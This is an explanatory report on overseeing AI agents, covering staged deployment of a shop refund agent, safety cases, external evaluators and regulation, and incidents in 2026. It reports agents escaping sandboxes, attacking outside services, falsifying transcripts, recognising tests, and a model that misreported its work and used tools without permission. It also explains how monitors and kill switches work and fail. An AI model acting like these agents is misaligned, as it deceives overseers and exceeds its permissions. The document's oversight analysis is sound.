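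This also makes estimates from sampling and monitoring less reliable, because they treat actions as independent. A company that has had two errors a day for a year may expect about two tomorrow, but one wrong change to a shared record can cause 200 in an hour. Limiting how many payments can rely on a recent, unconfirmed change would contain the damage even before anyone understood the cause.

Delegation also causes the problem that Peters-Gill and colleagues found with CaMeL, where a second agent trusts the first agent's instruction as if it came from a user. A monitor that watches only the second agent will treat the work as authorised. Claude Code's monitor therefore checks the instruction when the first agent hands over the work, while the monitor can still compare it with the user's request. It checks again when the result comes back, in case the second agent was misled by something it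 read. The first check can block the handover, but the second only adds a warning to the result.

#### Permitted actions that combine into something nobody permitted

One agent summarises salary records for the finance team and saves the summary in a shared folder. Another turns new files in the folder into a weekly digest, and a third emails the digest to contractors. Together, the agents have disclosed the company's salaries to contractors, but a monitor that judges each action separately may find nothing wrong because each agent has permission for what it does.

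Payments can combine in the same way. If five agents each receive the same $900 invoice and may pay anything under $1,000, the company can pay it five times without any agent breaking a rule. To catch this, the payment system has to check the invoice number against every agent's earlier payments. For the salaries, a label would have to stay with the data from the records to the email, much as CaMeL's tags do within a single agent.

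Fernandez recommends dividing a workflow among several agents, each with only the privileges its part needs. This limits what an attacker gains from any one agent, but it creates more handovers where information can end up in the wrong place. A thousand agents can form 499,500 pairs, and 10,000 can form nearly 50 million, about a hundred times as many. Most pairs never exchange anything, so a company can record which agents share a folder, database or message channel and concentrate on those pairs.

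## When is there enough evidence to deploy an agent or give it more freedom?

A company that can't review every action has to decide in advance how much an agent may do, and no single test result is enough to decide this. The usual approach is staged deployment, in which the company gives the agent a little more access at each step and studies the results before the next. Fortune's *OpenAI ex policy lead Brundage accuses the company of rewriting its AI* (2025) gives the example of a developer that lets a small group of internal testers use a model before releasing it to more people.

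Suppose a shop wants an agent to handle refunds. The shop receives about 600 requests a day, and its clerks grant 400 of them at an average of $30 each.

### Four stages

In offline tests, the agent deals with simulated customers, orders and payments, so the shop can safely find out what it does when a complaint contains hidden instructions or the order system returns nonsense. In TechTarget's *AI agent security*, Randall Hunt of the IT consultancy Caylent says that many teams test an agent when everything goes well, but far fewer test it with ambiguous instructions, failing tools or endless retries. In *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) want release decisions to consider how the agent worked as well as the result, for instance how often it broke a constraint. An agent that paid the right refund after trying to open another customer's account would pass a test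 that checked only the refund.

The next step is shadow running, which gives the shop its first evidence of how the agent handles real requests. The clerks decide requests as before. The agent receives the same requests, but its tool calls go to a stand-in that records them and changes nothing. If the agent disagrees with the clerks on 4 per cent of two weeks' requests, someone has to read 336 disagreements, and in some of them the clerk will have been wrong.

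However, during shadow running the customer is answering the clerk, so the shop never learns how a conversation would have continued if the agent had said something different. Fraudsters also have no reason to target an agent that can't pay them. And the agent still reads real names and addresses, so it needs the same limits on outgoing data as a live one.

In a limited release, the agent might answer 5 per cent of requests and pay refunds of up to $20, with a clerk approving anything larger. Customers now argue with it, and some will try to cheat it. But 5 per cent of the shop's business is at most 20 refunds a day, so collecting 3,000 would take at least 150 days. Even if the agent handled all 3,000 without a mistake, that would show only that its error rate is probably below one in a thousand. Most shops will widen access sooner and rely on enforced limits to contain the rare failures.

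| Stage | Evidence it adds | Who decides to go on | What sends the agent back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Behaviour under attack and in rare situations | The team that built the agent, using pass marks the security lead set beforehand | Any simulated refund that gets past a limit |
| Shadow running | The real mix of requests | The head of customer service, who knows which disagreements matter | A common type of request that the tests left out |
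| Limited release | Customers' replies and real attempts at fraud | The finance director, who answers for the losses | A refund to the wrong person, or losses above a figure set beforehand |
| Wider access | Volume, seasonal peaks, organised fraud | The finance director, at each increase | The same triggers, and any change of model, tool or limit |

In Hunt's version of the later stages, an agent starts with read-only access and then gets narrow write permissions, with transaction limits and explicit approvals. He would set an agent's freedom by how much damage it could do, how reversible its actions are and how well people can observe it. He also wants companies to monitor failed attempts. If an agent tries to pay a $400 refund every day and is refused, the shop loses no money, but it should know about the attempts before raising the limit.

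AI developers use similar stages for whole models. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model moves from sandboxed research to use by the company's own staff and then to outside customers, with a safety review before each move. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on sandboxes and monitoring because it can't yet count on the model's alignment. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions.

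David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's model launches, resigned over the company's practice of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems emerge, according to The Business Times' *‘Time for trial and error is over’*. He wants precautions closer to those in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Trial and error is sensible for a refund agent, because a typical mistake costs $30. Robinson's objection is strongest where the first serious mistake might be impossible to undo.

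### An assurance case for the refund agent

After the limited release, the shop could write down its argument for letting the agent handle every request, with refunds of up to $100.

- Claim: the agent cannot refund more than $100 on one order, pay out more than $15,000 in a day, or send money to any card except the one that paid. In addition, no more than 1 per cent of its refunds go to customers who weren't entitled to them.
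- Enforced limits: the payment service checks the amount, the day's total and the card, and refuses any refund that breaks a rule. The agent can't change the service's settings.
- Tests: testers attempted 400 forbidden refunds, including several small ones on a single order, and the service refused them all. Reviewers also checked a random 1,200 refunds that the agent had proposed during shadow running, and found 6 that were wrong.
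- Assumptions: the agent has no other way to give away money. The model, instructions and refund policy are the ones the shop tested. Customers will go on behaving as they did during the tests.
- Strongest doubt: people will learn what to say to get a refund.
- Remaining risk: fraud that stays under every limit until somebody notices it.

The payment service enforces the first sentence of the claim. The second sentence depends on the model, and the evidence for it is only just good enough. Six errors in 1,200 is a rate of 0.5 per cent, but the true rate could be about 1 per cent.

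The doubt about fraud is serious because shadow running couldn't have tested it. A customer who discovers that "the box arrived empty" always works can repeat the claim from new accounts. Genuine refunds come to about $12,000 a day, so under the $15,000 daily cap thieves can take $3,000 a day before honest customers are refused, and up to $15,000 if the thieves claim first. The finance director accepts that daily loss until someone notices it, so a daily fraud check would probably protect the shop more than another thousand test refunds.

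OpenAI's enterprise guide lists common kinds of failure and what to validate for each. The refund case doesn't cover everything on that list, because nobody has tested whether the shop can revoke the agent's access. The case also covers only money. The agent reads order histories and could disclose them, so the shop needs a separate claim about customer data, with its own evidence.

### What a change undoes

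Suppose the shop adds a tool that lets the agent issue store credit through a separate system. The 400 tests of the payment service are still accurate because that service hasn't changed. But the agent now has another way to give away value, so the case's first assumption is false. It could refund $100 to a customer's card and add $100 of credit for the same order without breaking either system's rules.

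The shop would need a limit on the combined total of refunds and credit, and tests that combine the two. It would also have to repeat the review of 1,200 decisions, at least with a smaller sample, because an agent that can offer credit may decide refunds differently.

A model update doesn't change the payment limits, but the 0.5 per cent error rate was measured on the old model. The shop can easily replay saved requests to the new model, but each replay is useful only until the new model's answers differ from those in the saved conversation. The shop also needs to test the new model with attacks adapted to it.

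Giving the agent more freedom is a change too, even if the software stays the same. If the shop wants to raise the limit from $100 to $500, its sample may contain very few orders that large, and a higher limit attracts more determined thieves. The shop can first keep running the agent in shadow on decisions the agent isn't yet allowed to make. The agent records what it would do with a $400 request, but a clerk decides. After a few months, the shop has evidence about the specific permission it's considering.

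OpenAI has a similar rule for its own safety reports. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* says the company must revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk, and must consider an update at least every six months. The triggers matter more than the six-month schedule, since OpenAI was already preparing a successor to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, less than a month after releasing it.

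### Safety cases before training continues

A safety case is an assurance case for the claim that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) said that developers should also be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop. That became a practical question in 2026, when unreleased agents attacked outsiders.

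On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. These tasks now often involve tools, so a model can do real damage during training.

A Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, sets out the procedure.

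1. The training team writes a case covering how it will discourage bad behaviour, contain the model and monitor it.
2. Someone else writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the case and gives an independent assessment of the risk. The training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run.
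4. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically. There must also be a plan to pause every affected run when someone discovers a problem, such as a new security flaw, that could invalidate the case.
5. Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check it.

Some of the technical requirements address problems that evaluators encountered earlier in the year. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that transcripts would go into storage that nobody can alter, and that developers would track how often a model recognises a test and block a run if the rate crosses a threshold. Automated graders would not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide its intentions from people who read that reasoning.

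The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard. By November, it listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced.

At the start of December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed something similar for the whole industry. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate before a model crossed each set level of capability. At the first level, they would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the model. The proposal would measure capability partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal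 leaves open who would enforce the levels.

### Objections to safety cases

People who set out to show that something is safe tend to notice evidence that it is safe. This confirmation bias is probably worse when an expensive training run is waiting for approval. OpenAI's dissent report is a good but partial remedy, because it makes someone responsible for finding faults. It will work only if that person has enough time, can read the raw records and doesn't suffer for delaying a colleague's project.

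A dissenter can still miss a risk that nobody has imagined. MIRI, a research institute that favours an international ban on building more powerful AI, argues in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that any list of worrying scenarios and warning signs will be incomplete, perhaps fatally. The best reply is to rely on limits that don't depend on the list. For example, cutting a training cluster off from the internet blocks many attacks that nobody thought of, but it doesn't stop a model from behaving well in training and badly after release.

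Safety cases also rarely include an estimate of how likely their conclusion is to be true. Suppose a case needs five assumptions to hold, and each has a 95 per cent chance of holding. If the assumptions are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent. If they aren't, it could be anywhere from 75 to 95 per cent, depending on how much they tend to fail together. A reader who sees five well-supported assumptions may easily overestimate the chance that all of them hold.

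Attaching a number to every step would help only where there is a basis for it. The shop can count wrong refunds, but nobody has a comparable measure of whether a new model will conceal its intentions, and a made-up 95 per cent would hide that lack of evidence. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, so the decisions will rest on unprincipled judgements made under commercial pressure.

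The people who judge OpenAI's cases also work for OpenAI. Individual vetoes reduce this problem because one doubtful leader can stop a run. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would extend the vetoes to the board and technical staff so that they aren't all held at one level of management. Outside judges may not be enough either. Westover expects dangerous work to continue even under a scheme in which third-party auditors decide, "but now with a stamp of approval".

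Westover's other main objection is that waiting for a safety case to fail could mean acting too late, which he compares to braking only when the car is near the cliff. Someone might also steal a company's models before it deploys them, and a safety case about deployment wouldn't cover that risk. OpenAI's proposal partly addresses the timing problem because it applies during training. But Westover would prefer fixed restrictions that don't depend on judging each model, such as a six-month delay before companies can use a new model for AI research. He accepts that using safety cases to set the pace could also pause work for too long.

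These objections are much weaker for the refund agent. It can lose at most $15,000 in a day, the shop can count its mistakes, and a clerk can take over within a day. Nobody knows the worst outcome of a frontier training run, so the argument has to provide the assurance that the shop gets from its payment service.

### What developers held back in 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its work immediately after the attack on Hugging Face. The attack also reached four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company paused every use of its frontier models in research clusters that could run code or reach the internet, and examined each workload separately before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models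 it meant to deploy, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI cited the attack as a reason, along with early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its own framework.

Work resumed as OpenAI moved it into better-isolated environments with more monitoring. The monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it watches. In June, on-call staff had reviewed an alert and advised that the run could continue. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The system is meant to raise the alert within 30 minutes of detecting something, so an agent might still run for about an hour after detection before the work is paused.

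NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports another incident in September, when an internal research model exploited a misconfiguration to gain limited internet access. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models, then resumed on 1 October after adding safeguards and barring internet access during frontier training.

Some of the evidence about those safeguards became public three weeks later. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company had its strongest models attack the new defences. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. METR and Redwood Research, the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, also reported several new vulnerabilities. It's better for testers to find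 these flaws than for a model to find them during training, but the findings suggest that OpenAI will have to keep retesting whether its training environment is isolated.

The ability to stop a run is also worth testing. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports Robinson's account of a recent incident in which a kill switch failed to stop a rogue agent. In November, OpenAI's *Control Room* introduced a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The models also stop if Control Room itself fails.

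The decision about GPT-6.1 Astra was different because the model was finished. OpenAI cancelled its release in late September after researchers at the company raised concerns during internal testing. thezvi quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, telling the *Wall Street Journal* that the model was less honest with users than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done. She said it was also worse about pushing ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. An update can therefore be less safe than the model it is meant to replace. OpenAI hopes to train new models from the same base, and they will have to pass their own tests.

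A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra even though outside testers had told the company they couldn't tell whether it was safe, according to Rodriguez (2026) in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*. OpenAI had a good deal of other evidence, including its own tests, in which Astra did better than its predecessor. Still, it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because tests showed bad behaviour, but released GPT-6 Astra although some tests were inconclusive. A safety case is meant to make the developer show that a system is safe, so an inconclusive test counts as a gap in the argument.

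Anthropic halted its cyber evaluations when it began searching its records in July, and restarted them at the end of August under stricter rules it had set for itself and its suppliers. It later delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, and said the delay was unrelated to any security incident.

Anthropic and OpenAI each decided for themselves when to stop and when they had done enough to start again. Pausing puts a company at a disadvantage if its rivals carry on. OpenAI says this happened to it, and that it paused without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

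### Ordinary practice

Most companies that deploy agents have no advisory group or chief scientist with a veto. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at Omdia, told TechTarget that many businesses lack the expertise to deploy agents themselves and depend heavily on vendors. He said many still rely on short tests and human oversight, which become less effective as agents make longer plans and use more tools.

Like Hunt's remarks, these are professional impressions, with no figures for how many organisations test their agents before release or keep testing them afterwards. Su and Hunt also have a commercial interest in the subject, since Omdia, which belongs to the same company as TechTarget, sells research to businesses, and Hunt's consultancy sells help with IT projects. Their account is believable because regular testing is a lot of work. Su wants companies to keep red teaming in an environment close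 to the live one, and Hunt recommends continuous tests based on records of real use and periodic attacks by professionals. A shop with one refund agent could manage a modest version of this, but a company with forty agents whose supplier updates the model every few months would be retesting something nearly every week.

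## Who checks the developers and the organisations that use agents?

Most of the evidence about how agents behave comes from the companies that build them. Businesses that deploy agents, and anyone whose systems those agents might reach, usually have to take that evidence on trust. An outside check can give them better evidence, but it needs five things.

- Independence: the checker loses nothing by reporting bad news. A fee can compromise this, and so can shares, other contracts or the hope of being invited back.
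- Access: the checker can examine the systems and records that matter, including ones the company didn't think to offer.
- Competence: the checker knows how agents fail and how tests of them can mislead.
- Freedom to publish: people outside the company learn what the checker found and what the checker couldn't examine.
- Power to compel a change: somebody can order a fix, or stop the work until there is one.

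Any of these can be missing while the other four are in place. Suppose the shop with the refund agent hires a consultant who knows the subject, reads every log and is free to publish what she likes. Readers would still have good reason to doubt a favourable report if she earned commission from the agent's supplier. Even without that tie, her work would make customers no safer if the shop ignored her advice.

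### The investigation at OpenAI

In late July 2026, OpenAI let two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research study how its agents had behaved in the attack on Hugging Face. METR's report describes the terms of their access in unusual detail.

The investigators took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the records. METR reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it wasn't short of other money.

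OpenAI gave the investigators more access as the work went on. They had planned to spend two days on site. On their first two visits, they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. This search could miss agents that had used the message board for something else. The investigators pointed out gaps in the data in their draft reports, and OpenAI invited them back twice, bringing the total to six days. On the last visit, it gave them 1,196 transcripts found with a simple search for use of the board.

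The investigators then checked whether this larger set was complete by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95 per cent of the board's activity, so they didn't have to rely only on OpenAI's assurance.

A more serious gap was that the investigators couldn't run the main model, an unreleased internal model used by about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't run it either. The investigators therefore couldn't do experiments like Anthropic's replays of its own incidents.

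OpenAI set the dates to be covered, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. These included which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI asked for one of the seven, which was whether the benchmark had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement excluded several other questions:

- whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern
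- how training had produced it
- whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances
- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and how far the break-in had gone
- whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate.

A company deciding whether to rely on OpenAI's controls would want answers to most of these.

The investigators were specialists, but they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5 per cent or so of the attacking agents. METR found that Sol often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The investigators didn't catch Sol lying, but weren't confident they would have noticed.

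OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It limited the public version of the report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The private version had more than 100, and the public version paraphrases some of the rest. OpenAI's feedback on the draft also led to changes in structure, emphasis and tone. The report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except what the text notes. The investigators had no power to order a change.

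#### The objection and the defence

Critics said a report on these terms shouldn't be called independent. OpenAI could remove text from this report and decline to invite the same people after the next incident. It also gained the good publicity of an outside investigation without giving up control. Some critics wanted an investigator with powers like those of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which doesn't need an airline's permission to investigate a crash.

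As the investigator, METR acknowledges that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that it knew its report might discourage developers from inviting researchers in after serious incidents. These concerns affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but METR stands by its substantive conclusions. It also points out that OpenAI brought in outsiders before finishing its own investigation and readily gave them access to staff and data.

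The critics are right about METR's independence, since METR says that the prospect of future access influenced how it wrote. But it still reported publicly that about 700 agents had joined an attack and that some had falsified their own transcripts, findings that are unflattering to OpenAI. The report is fairly strong evidence of what the agents did, but it provides very little evidence of how well OpenAI managed them, because the terms excluded that question.

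### METR's call for root-cause investigations

METR had published a more ambitious plan on 28 July, the day before it agreed on terms with OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes the proposal. Companies would keep systematic records of incidents in which agents act against their developers' or users' intentions, and investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead those investigations or at least review them thoroughly.

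There would be many such incidents to investigate. In May, METR's *Frontier Risk Report* documented 44, using models and information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In some, agents escaped from sandboxes, invented results or tried to hide what they had done.

A record of what an agent did is not enough to explain why it did it, and first explanations can be unreliable. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the research site Alignment Forum, argues that a harmful action doesn't on its own prove misalignment, because the model may have had a benign reason. An agent that deletes a log might be hiding something or following an instruction to free up disk space. The post says that researchers who looked more closely at worrying behaviour have mostly found benign explanations. Anthropic's experience in 2026 went the other way, since its replays pointed to faults in the models'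 reasoning that its first account had played down.

Under METR's plan, investigators would therefore get much more access than OpenAI gave. They could run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. They would have complete transcripts or the original test environments, and could interview staff. They could also search the training data with automated classifiers, for example to see how often similar incidents had occurred during training. At OpenAI, the investigators got a large set of transcripts and spoke to nine researchers in some depth, but they couldn't run the main model, and how the behaviour arose in training was out of scope.

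The most thorough method would be an ablation test, in which researchers remove part of the training data, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour changes. The retraining would probably need the developer's cooperation. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests narrower ones in the meantime to establish the basic facts.

In October, METR added that developers should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical, because AI systems were starting to cover up evidence. METR's investigation of Anthropic's four incidents, still unpublished in December, could test the plan more fully.

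### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works at a developer for weeks or months, with access closer to an employee's. Investigations start after something has gone wrong, but an embedded evaluator can look for problems before they cause an incident.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the older practice of testing a finished model shortly before release is too late, because some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using the model internally. Many of these risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every deployment and what staff do after an alert, and a test of the model can't measure those. Models can also recognise that they are being tested. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in the conclusion. The Hugging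 Face attack still supports it, because the trouble began during training and internal tests, before a pre-release check would have taken place.

Anthropic pledged in September to host such evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would too, with "employee-like access". The companies then had to agree on terms. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, both had sought significant control over what outsiders could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. There is some reason for this fear. In August, METR disclosed two security incidents in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they accessed no sensitive information. But to assess the risk, an evaluator may need some of what a company regards as a trade secret, such as how it trained a model.

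#### What Anthropic has done

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team this access. The company said that evaluators should be independent and, in particular, shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate.

The term "embedded evaluator" covers three levels of access that Anthropic is developing. At the first, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need the company's approval to publish. At the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions, which they may challenge in public. At the third, they have employee-like access and publication rights similar to those at the second. METR has third-level access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, has first-level access and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report.

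A different problem is that Anthropic's first named partner, the consultancy Accenture, has other business with it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratory it assesses. Accenture's staff may do excellent work, but the company wouldn't meet that condition because it would be assessing a business partner.

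#### What OpenAI has done

OpenAI restricted an early external review of its internal monitoring system. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test the system from 21 July to 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that both researchers were accompanied on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators had no right to disclose what it removed. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws in its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified the fixes.

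On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for a first phase of embedded assessments. The organisations' jobs differ considerably, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

- Apollo Research will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
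- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. It also has a preliminary agreement to assess the monitors.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's evaluations of alignment after training.
- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve them.

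METR's task comes closest to checking the stage at which the summer's trouble began. METR can choose its own priorities, but only within the run and the access that OpenAI has agreed to. Mowshowitz points out that Goodfire's role is more like a contractor's. He also cites a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work may well make models safer, but an assessment written mainly for the developer is a weak substitute for one the public can read.

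#### The terms compared

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Non-profit, chosen by Anthropic | Chosen by OpenAI |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff |
| People | Six, with Anthropic hardware and office space | Six, for four months |
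| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings on risks, incidents and practices | Two reports, including questions that Apollo couldn't assess |
| Redaction | Narrowly defined, and METR can question it publicly | Confidential material, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo also can't publish what OpenAI staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a weekend. Apollo can report this if it finds the gap in the logs. If it can't find the gap and OpenAI declines to confirm the story, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also gives the company some control over whether Apollo can publish facts that staff remember but nobody recorded.

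Critics focused on how hard it would be to have those conversations. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. That would probably deter employees from reporting problems their managers would prefer to keep quiet. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

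OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list and can request statements about things they have learned informally.

Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, welcomes the programme as a voluntary step by OpenAI but says it falls short of Altman's pledge. He seems right that a list of approved contacts is less than "employee-like access". The publication terms have nevertheless improved since the summer, when the two evaluators couldn't reveal what OpenAI had cut from their summary. Apollo can now explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

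Neither set of announced terms gives an evaluator a veto over a training run or a release. Evaluators can embarrass a company into making a change. This may work well for developers that depend on public trust, but it works less well when the change would cause months of delay and the finding is hard to explain.

### Who can compel a change?

#### The White House accord

On 29 September, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. According to ITPro, OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as part of fulfilling the accord.

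The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. It covers agent testing only as far as each company lets assessors examine the controls on its tests. It doesn't bind developers that didn't sign or businesses that deploy the companies' agents. Tom's Guide observes that the companies still have considerable control over what outsiders see, which risks they investigate and what they tell the public.

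#### Courts and regulators

Public authorities can force companies to do things that an invited evaluator can only request. A court, for example, can order a company to hand over documents and change its practices. In November, California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The allegations are so far only one side's case, and a lawsuit usually begins after the harm is done. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has also opened an investigation of AI laboratories.

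These authorities are independent of the developers and have legal power, but they may lack the technical knowledge to judge whether a sandbox was adequate. METR and Apollo have that knowledge but no legal power. A regulator that could appoint specialists and order a developer to admit them would have both.

#### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard its output and stop it.

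The EU had planned to apply these duties from August 2026, but postponed them in July. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. So no company was legally obliged to meet Article 14 yet in December 2026.

Once the duties apply, they will cover only some agents. An agent that rejects job applicants would be covered, while one that processes invoices or gives refunds in a shop normally would not. The Act also generally exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market, so Article 14 doesn't cover a developer's sandboxed hacking tests. Even where Article 14 applies, a person with a stop button may not use it in time, as the experiments with tired reviewers showed.

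#### Two California proposals

California's legislators have proposed two other ways to organise outside checks. One, the 2025 version of SB 813, would have the state approve private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would be voluntary and would give developers some protection in lawsuits over harm. That protection would give developers a reason to accept scrutiny, but it would also shield careless developers if the certifier's standards were lax.

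The 2025 version of AB 1405 would require auditors to enrol with a state agency and create a way for the public to report their misconduct. This would help with auditors' independence and competence, but it wouldn't cover how developers should test agents or how businesses should deploy them.

| | Whom it binds | Agent testing | Agent deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Providers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Not a developer's internal tests | Yes, in high-risk uses |
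| White House accord | Nobody in law; six companies have made promises | Yes, through the companies' safety controls | Not their customers' deployments |
| SB 813, 2025 version | Developers that choose certification | Only through the certifier's standards | Only through the certifier's standards |
| AB 1405, 2025 version | AI auditors | Neither directly | Neither directly |

#### NIST's work on standards

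Auditors also need standards to audit against. In February 2026, NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative to support industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents work together, and research on agent security and identity. The initiative's early publications include a concept paper on how organisations could identify software agents and authorise what they do. NIST has also published an analysis of the responses to its January questions on agent security.

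These documents collect problems and proposals, and none is a standard that an agent can pass or fail. NIST's guidance is also voluntary, but it could still matter a great deal, because a law or contract can require a company to follow a standard that NIST has no power to impose.

### The Medicare portal

An outside check also has to include informing the people whose systems an agent has entered. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and told the Australian government in September. ITPro lists the hacking of an Australian government website among the admissions that followed the Hugging Face attack.

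Between two and four months therefore passed before the government heard from OpenAI. The delay had two parts that need different remedies. From June to August, OpenAI didn't know what its agent had done, so a rule requiring it to report what it knew would have made no difference. Live monitoring or an independent search of its records might have helped. From August to September, OpenAI knew but had not yet told the government. A legal deadline for notifying the victim could shorten that part.

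The organisation that runs a portal needs the warning early because it holds evidence that the developer doesn't. It may be able to tell from its logs which records an agent opened, but it may delete those logs after a fixed period. It can also limit the damage by changing passwords and warning the people affected. If the developer waits until it fully understands why its agent acted, the organisation loses time to take these steps. A better rule would require the developer to send a short first notice as soon as it has good reason to suspect its agent, and a fuller account later.

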